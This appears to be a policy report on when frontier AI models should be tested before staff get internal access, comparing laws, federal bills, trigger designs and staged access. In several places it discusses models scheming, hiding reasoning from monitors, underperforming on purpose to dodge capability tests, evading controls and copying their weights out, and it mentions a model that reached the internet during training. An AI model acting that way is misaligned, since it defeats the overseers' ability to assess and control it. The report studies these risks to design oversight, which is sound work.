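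The two documents also differ in the risks they emphasise. OpenAI's announcement says the new framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework does not track the last two. It tracks AI self-improvement, which the announcement does not name, though the announcement's list is not meant to be complete.

Keeping two documents, the Preparedness Framework and the governance framework, may let OpenAI choose which promises a state can enforce. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, concerned a safeguard promised in the Preparedness Framework. In November, six months after the governance framework, OpenAI described a review that takes place before internal deployment. Unless OpenAI has added this review to the governance framework, the company could argue that skipping the review breaks no promise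 covered by the law.

The wording of New York's law gives the state two possible answers. First, the law defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Preparedness Framework fits that description whatever OpenAI calls it. Second, the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. OpenAI could be liable for falsely saying that it reviewed every model before internal deployment, even if the review was voluntary. No court has tested either argument because the law is not yet in force.

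Companies also have a reason to make vaguer promises if those promises are enforceable. New York lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could drop a testing requirement on 1 March, give staff an untested model on 2 March and explain the change on 31 March. This would leave a public record, which the company would not have to provide if it abandoned an unpublished practice.

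### The gaps that Kwon and Casper found

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three weaknesses in how such laws treat internal use: their scope is unclear, assessments go out of date as models change, and regulators depend on what companies tell them.

They criticise both state laws for leaving "extensive" internal use undefined. They are right about the RAISE Act, whose final text defines sixteen terms but not this one. If fifty engineers used a model for a month, that might count as extensive use, or the company might call it a trial. But the word limits only the review that accompanies the decision to use a model. A company that called its use a trial could postpone that review, but it would still have to assess and manage the risks from internal use and cover them in its three-monthly summaries. The new office could also define the term, because it can issue regulations to implement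 the law.

The second gap is harder to close with a definition. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, but the company can treat each change as too small to require a new assessment. The EU code has the same problem, since signatories judge for themselves whether changes have materially undermined their earlier conclusions. The summaries in California and New York limit how long such changes can go unmentioned, but not how long staff can use the changed system.

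A regulator can't request test results for a model it doesn't know exists. New York reduces this problem by requiring large developers to register, but the register lists companies, not their internal models. California has no register. Both states receive summaries, without the underlying data or any independent way to check them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site.

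*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, accepts that companies should design their own risk management because they have much of the expertise. But it says California should build its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Illinois has gone further and will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. An auditor could check whether a company carried out a promised review before its staff used a model, but not whether the promise was demanding enough.

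### Federal bills pending in December 2026

Three federal proposals, none of them law, would give the government power to block dangerous models. They differ most on whether the government would get involved before a company's staff use a model.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, does not depend entirely on a model's release. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes a model's development, storage and use in its definition of catastrophic risk. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This emergency power could apply to a model no customer had ever used, but it does not require a company to finish any tests before its staff start using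 a model.

The July version would also have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Trahan published a summary on 19 November of a revised version that would let states keep more protective laws. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

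The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the checking. These would be the strictest release requirements of any law or bill described here, but the Act would not restrict internal use.

The same article describes the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three, and it applies at the earliest stage. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. The government could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

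Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft on 2 December, so it is at an earlier stage than the other two. How well it would control internal use depends on what happens when a model fails. Hashim and colleagues describe a power to block a model's *release* if it seems unacceptably dangerous. To block staff use, the government might have to rely on its emergency authority, which is reserved for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A model that hid its reasoning from monitors might be a poor choice for research work but still not meet that standard.

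A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast points out that it covers only systems offered to third parties, which leaves out internal models, and that it excludes incidents during structured testing. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but it would probably not have applied to that attack.

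The SAFE AI Act would cover internal models. Its emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, government testing before internal use would probably not begin until September 2028.

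## What event should trigger testing, if not release?

A developer should test a model before giving staff access to it if the model is clearly more capable than the last one tested. The developer should also test when it changes what a model is allowed to do, because new tools or less supervision can make a model more dangerous even if its weights stay the same. Testing on a fixed schedule is useful mainly to catch what the other triggers miss. No single trigger is enough, and a determined company could avoid any of them.

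| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internal access | A new model, before any employee relies on it | Later versions, and harm during training | Present a new model as an update to an old one |
| Set rise in measured capability | Large jumps, even in models that stay internal | Skills that the measure leaves out | Choose an insensitive measure, or put little effort into getting good results from the model |
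| Set rise in training compute | Large training runs, before they start | Gains from better algorithms and training data | Stay just below the limit |
| Fixed calendar | Small changes that add up | New models between test dates | Introduce a model just after a test |
| More autonomy, tools or users | Greater exposure to the same model | A stronger model with the same permissions | Expand permissions in many small steps |

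First access is a fairly easy trigger to define because a company can look up the date it opened a model to employees. If the trigger were first use, the company could argue for weeks about when employees' experiments became real work. But testing at first access is too late for a model that causes trouble during training, as one of OpenAI's did in September when it got onto the internet.

A company knows roughly how much computing power a training run will need, so it can prepare for a compute trigger before the model exists. But a fixed limit soon goes out of date. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. New York's law sets its limit at 10^26, so it apparently would not have covered those models. Anthropic's former fourfold trigger avoided part of this problem by counting better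 algorithms as well as hardware.

A trigger based only on pretraining would miss even more. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining results hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all the company's progress in that period came from later training and the move to models that reason before answering.

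### Which measure of capability?

A capability trigger is the most direct of the five, but it depends on what the developer measures. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross a limit only after making a specific advance in understanding and monitoring their models. He also wants shared standards for evaluating such models and attacking the safety arguments about them to be in place by the time anyone first uses the models.

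In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), objects that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Pachocki acknowledges a similar limitation. IT之家 reports a pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of 0.876 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 0.902 for its o3 model. But o3 scored higher on a capability index, 149 to 137. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3.

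A general capability index can also miss an important change. Anthropic's Model 2 was barely ahead of Mythos 5 on such an index, but well ahead on the measure of how far a model can substitute for the company's own researchers. A developer should therefore track several measures and run a full test if any of them rises sharply.

A broad measure is still worth including because a developer may not know which skill to look for. Pachocki expects further gains in prediction to bring new abilities and warns that "we may not be testing for them today". A jump in the broad measure would at least give the developer a reason to investigate.

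### What the main proposals would require

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, proposed that evaluators test a highly advanced model before staff get access to it. Evaluators would first test whether the model could secretly pursue its own aims, which the researchers call scheming, and whether it could evade the company's controls. These tests would come first because a scheming model could deliberately fail the others.

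The company would decide in advance how to respond to each result. It might require two people to authorise certain uses, or limit how much critical code the model could write on its own. If the results were bad enough, staff would not get access to the model. By the time a model could replace a top AI researcher, the company would also need to meet at least level 4 on RAND's security scale.

A dedicated team would run the tests, and a separate board would decide whether staff could use the model, which staff could use it and for what. Stix and colleagues prefer a board of outside experts, since employees have more conflicts of interest. This would take the final decision away from the executives who want to use the model. The board would get regular updates on models that the company keeps changing, but the proposal doesn't specify how much change would require a new decision.

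In their April 2026 guide, Delaney and colleagues propose that developers write a safety case on whether the model or a malicious employee has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. If any of the three had increased since the last safety case, the developer would have to submit a new one. Giving an agent access to training systems, for instance, increases its opportunity even if its abilities stay the same. A serious, unforeseen incident would also require a new safety case.

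The developer would have 14 days to submit the update. It would also report every three months, in case small changes had added up to a large one. Together these rules cover capability, permissions and elapsed time, but they wouldn't require the developer to submit the update before internal use. Staff could use a riskier model for two weeks before the regulator received an explanation of why it was safe.

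The developer would also judge for itself whether its safety case still held. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify one that would be hard for a company to game. Delaney and colleagues would require each report to include the strongest arguments against its own conclusions and explain any missing evidence. This would make a poor report easier to spot, but somebody would still need the authority to reject it.

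In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a report whenever a company significantly changes how it uses internal models, or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They are most concerned with work that shapes the company's AI development, such as generating training data or maintaining core systems. A new use of this kind would require a report even if an existing safety case covered the risk.

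They acknowledge that frequent reports could encourage companies to rush. They also leave "significant change" for others to define, though they suggest Delaney and colleagues' safety-case test as one approach. One of the disclosures they consider most important, the proportion of changes to a company's training process that a human expert reviews, could help define the term. If that figure fell from 90% to 40%, the company's models would have gained a lot of autonomy, whatever the company called the change. A rule could require a new test whenever the figure fell by a set amount.

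In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum recommended testing for different risks at different times. Developers can wait until closer to release to test for misuse by people with few resources, because such misuse usually needs wide access to a model. They should test earlier for autonomy, deception and abilities that would be especially dangerous if a sophisticated attacker stole the weights. The Forum also recommends earlier and more thorough tests when there are large jumps in capability.

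The Forum adds that a company can learn from a deployment it can quickly reverse, but only about risks that grow gradually. This is a good reason to allow limited staff trials of a coding assistant but to be much stricter with an agent that could copy its weights to an outside server in an afternoon. The Forum also describes a training-compute threshold below which models can skip the assessment, except for specialised models such as those trained mainly on biological sequences.

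The Forum's advice is not binding, and its members are the developers it would apply to. But it is useful for choosing tests, which the reporting proposals mostly leave open. The best combination would be to require testing before access, as Stix and colleagues propose, and to use Delaney and colleagues' three factors to decide when a changed model needs another test.

### An invented example

Suppose a company plans to give a new model to its staff on day 0. It finishes a slightly better version on day 30 and a much better one on day 60, which it plans to release on day 90. A full test takes 10 days.

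The example assumes that testing can't start until a version is finished and that every version passes. Each version replaces the last as soon as staff are allowed to use it. While staff wait for a new version, they keep using the previous one. While they wait for the day-0 version, they use an older model that the company has already tested. Waiting does not slow the development of later versions. The day-0 version is a large improvement on that older model, and the company can measure such improvements instantly.

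Under the release trigger, the company needs its results by day 90, so it starts testing on day 80. The calendar trigger requires a test every 90 days, and the next one happens to start on day 45, but staff don't have to wait for the results. The other triggers make staff wait. A day of staff use counts as untested if the version in use has not completed its own full test. A day counts as delay if a version is finished but staff cannot use it because of a test.

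| Trigger | Days on which tests run | Untested staff use | Part of this on the much better version | Delay for staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 80–90 | 90 days | 30 days | 0 days |
| First access to the model | 0–10 | 60 days | 30 days | 10 days |
| First access to each version | 0–10, 30–40, 60–70 | 0 days | 0 days | 30 days |
| Large rise in capability | 0–10, 60–70 | 40 days | 0 days | 20 days |
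| Calendar, every 90 days | 45–55 | 85 days | 30 days | 0 days |

None of the triggers delays the release. But if the company tested only on a schedule, or only at first access to the model, customers would get the much better version without a full test, so either trigger would also need a release gate.

With the capability trigger, staff use the slightly better version untested for 30 days, and for another 10 while they wait for its successor. Compared with testing every version, the company avoids 10 days of delay but accepts 40 days of untested use. That trade is reasonable if the version is only slightly better, but not if the measurement missed a new ability to evade monitors.

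The effect of testing on a calendar schedule depends heavily on the start date. If the company tested every 30 days, starting on day 0, untested use would fall to 30 days. If it started on day 25, the first two results would each arrive five days after staff switched to a newer version, and the third would arrive five days after release, so all 90 days of use would be untested despite three full tests.

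Some of the assumptions favour the stricter triggers. In a real company, staff use the latest model to build the next one, so a 10-day wait in March could postpone a version due in April, and a failed test would make the wait longer. But evaluators could start on a late checkpoint 10 days before training ended. That could remove the delay, though the results would be for a somewhat weaker model.

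### Training that never stops

In the example, it is obvious when a new version arrives. But a company that trains continuously might update its internal model every night, and Charnock and colleagues note that there may then be no natural moment at which to report.

The company can catch much of the change that builds up in small steps by comparing each version with the last one it fully tested. Suppose the model gains one point a week on a capability index, and the rule requires a full test after a rise of five points. A test is due after five weeks if the company compares each week's model with the last one it fully tested, but never if it compares each model only with the previous week's. The same method works for permissions, so ten tools added one at a time since the last test count as ten new tools.

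The company can also keep training the model every night but give staff a fixed copy, which they use until a newer one has passed the tests. Staff would always be slightly behind the latest version, which is a real disadvantage when competing with other developers, but the evaluators would know exactly which model their results apply to.

### Finding out whether a test is due

A developer has to measure a model's capability before it can apply a capability trigger. If a quick screening test took two days in the invented example, running it on all three versions would raise the total delay from 20 days to 26. Staff would still use untested versions for 40 days. Screening takes much less time than fully testing every version, but it will miss some changes.

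The Frontier Model Forum says that developers can run light tests throughout training, and that some have begun to build dashboards that show the results live. This would save most of those six days, because the company would know by the end of training whether the model had made a large jump. Scores are imprecise, so the rule also needs a safety buffer like the one Stein-Perlman wanted from OpenAI. If the limit is five points and the error could be two, a rise of three points should trigger a full test.

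Capability triggers are also the easiest for a model to defeat by underperforming on purpose. If the model scores badly in the screening, the full test never happens. A first-access or calendar trigger still leads to a test, although the model could underperform in that test too. The Forum therefore suggests more thorough testing after an unexpectedly low score as well as after a high one. A low score may come from a fault in the test, but the developer should find out before giving staff the model.

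Pretraining loss could be a useful cross-check here, despite its weaknesses as a limit. If a model predicts text much better than its predecessor but does no better on tests of skill, it may be hiding some of its ability. This check would sometimes raise false alarms. For example, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a worse score, and the obvious explanation is that o3 had more training in reasoning. After a false alarm, the developer would run a test it could have skipped, which takes 10 days in the invented example.

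No trigger solves the problem if the model can also deceive its evaluators in the full test. Stix and colleagues expect that developers will eventually have to test their safeguards on the assumption that a scheming model has passed evaluation undetected. Developers would then ask how much damage such a model could do with the access it was about to receive, so they would have to examine its permissions as much as the model itself.

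### Widening access in stages

A developer can extend a small monitored trial into a series of stages, requiring more evidence each time it widens access. There is a precedent in chemicals regulation. Stix and colleagues point out that American rules on test marketing a new chemical cover the maximum number of people who may receive it.

For an AI model, the stages could look like this:

| Stage | Who or what may use the model | What the developer needs first |
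|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluators, in isolation | A check that the test environment is sealed |
| 2 | A small group, with live monitoring and no access to sensitive systems | A quick screening, including tests for scheming |
| 3 | Most staff, for work that people review | Full dangerous-capability evaluations and results from the small group |
| 4 | Agents that run unattended or change training systems | Tests of whether the model can evade the actual monitors |
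| 5 | People outside the company | Tests of the safeguards against misuse |

The Forum supports something close to the second stage. It suggests that after a significant jump in capability, developers may limit a model to essential teams until safeguards are ready. OpenAI's reviews before internal and external deployment follow a similar order, with fewer steps.

If the company in the invented example has 2,000 employees, the release trigger lets all of them use the much better version untested for 30 days, which is 60,000 person-days. With staged access, screening takes two days, and then 20 people use the model during the 10-day full test. That is 200 person-days, or one three-hundredth as much. The other employees wait 12 days for access. The company would also have to limit how many agents each of the 20 could run.

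Much of this testing could take place during the 14 days Anthropic waits before using a new frontier model for research on future ones. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study the model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The 12 days of screening and testing in the example would fit within that period, so they would not delay that research further.

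Under the longer wait of 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law, the company in the example would release the model before using it to improve its successor. If the wait started when training ended on day 60, the company could not begin that internal use until at least day 120, a month after customers got the model. This order is odd, but it is defensible if automated AI research is the greater danger, and it would give outsiders time to find faults in the model first.

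Rules of this kind depend on the company classifying its own work correctly. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait, and what counts as capabilities work. An experiment on making a model follow instructions more reliably could easily be both. The company could reduce the problem by defining the stages in terms of access. An evaluator working inside the company could check whether an agent can change the training code, since that is a matter of fact.

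The company also has to know what its agents can access. Anthropic's August risk report has a section on an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, according to Mowshowitz's list of its contents. A rule requiring a test before agents get such access would help only if the company's systems enforced it, because otherwise people might not notice that a test was due.

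If a company's software always uses the latest model, a much better model could receive every permission granted to the tested version it replaces. The new model would go from the first stage to the fourth in one step, without any employee deciding to expand its access. Each substantially new version should therefore start with few permissions and get the rest as its own results come in.
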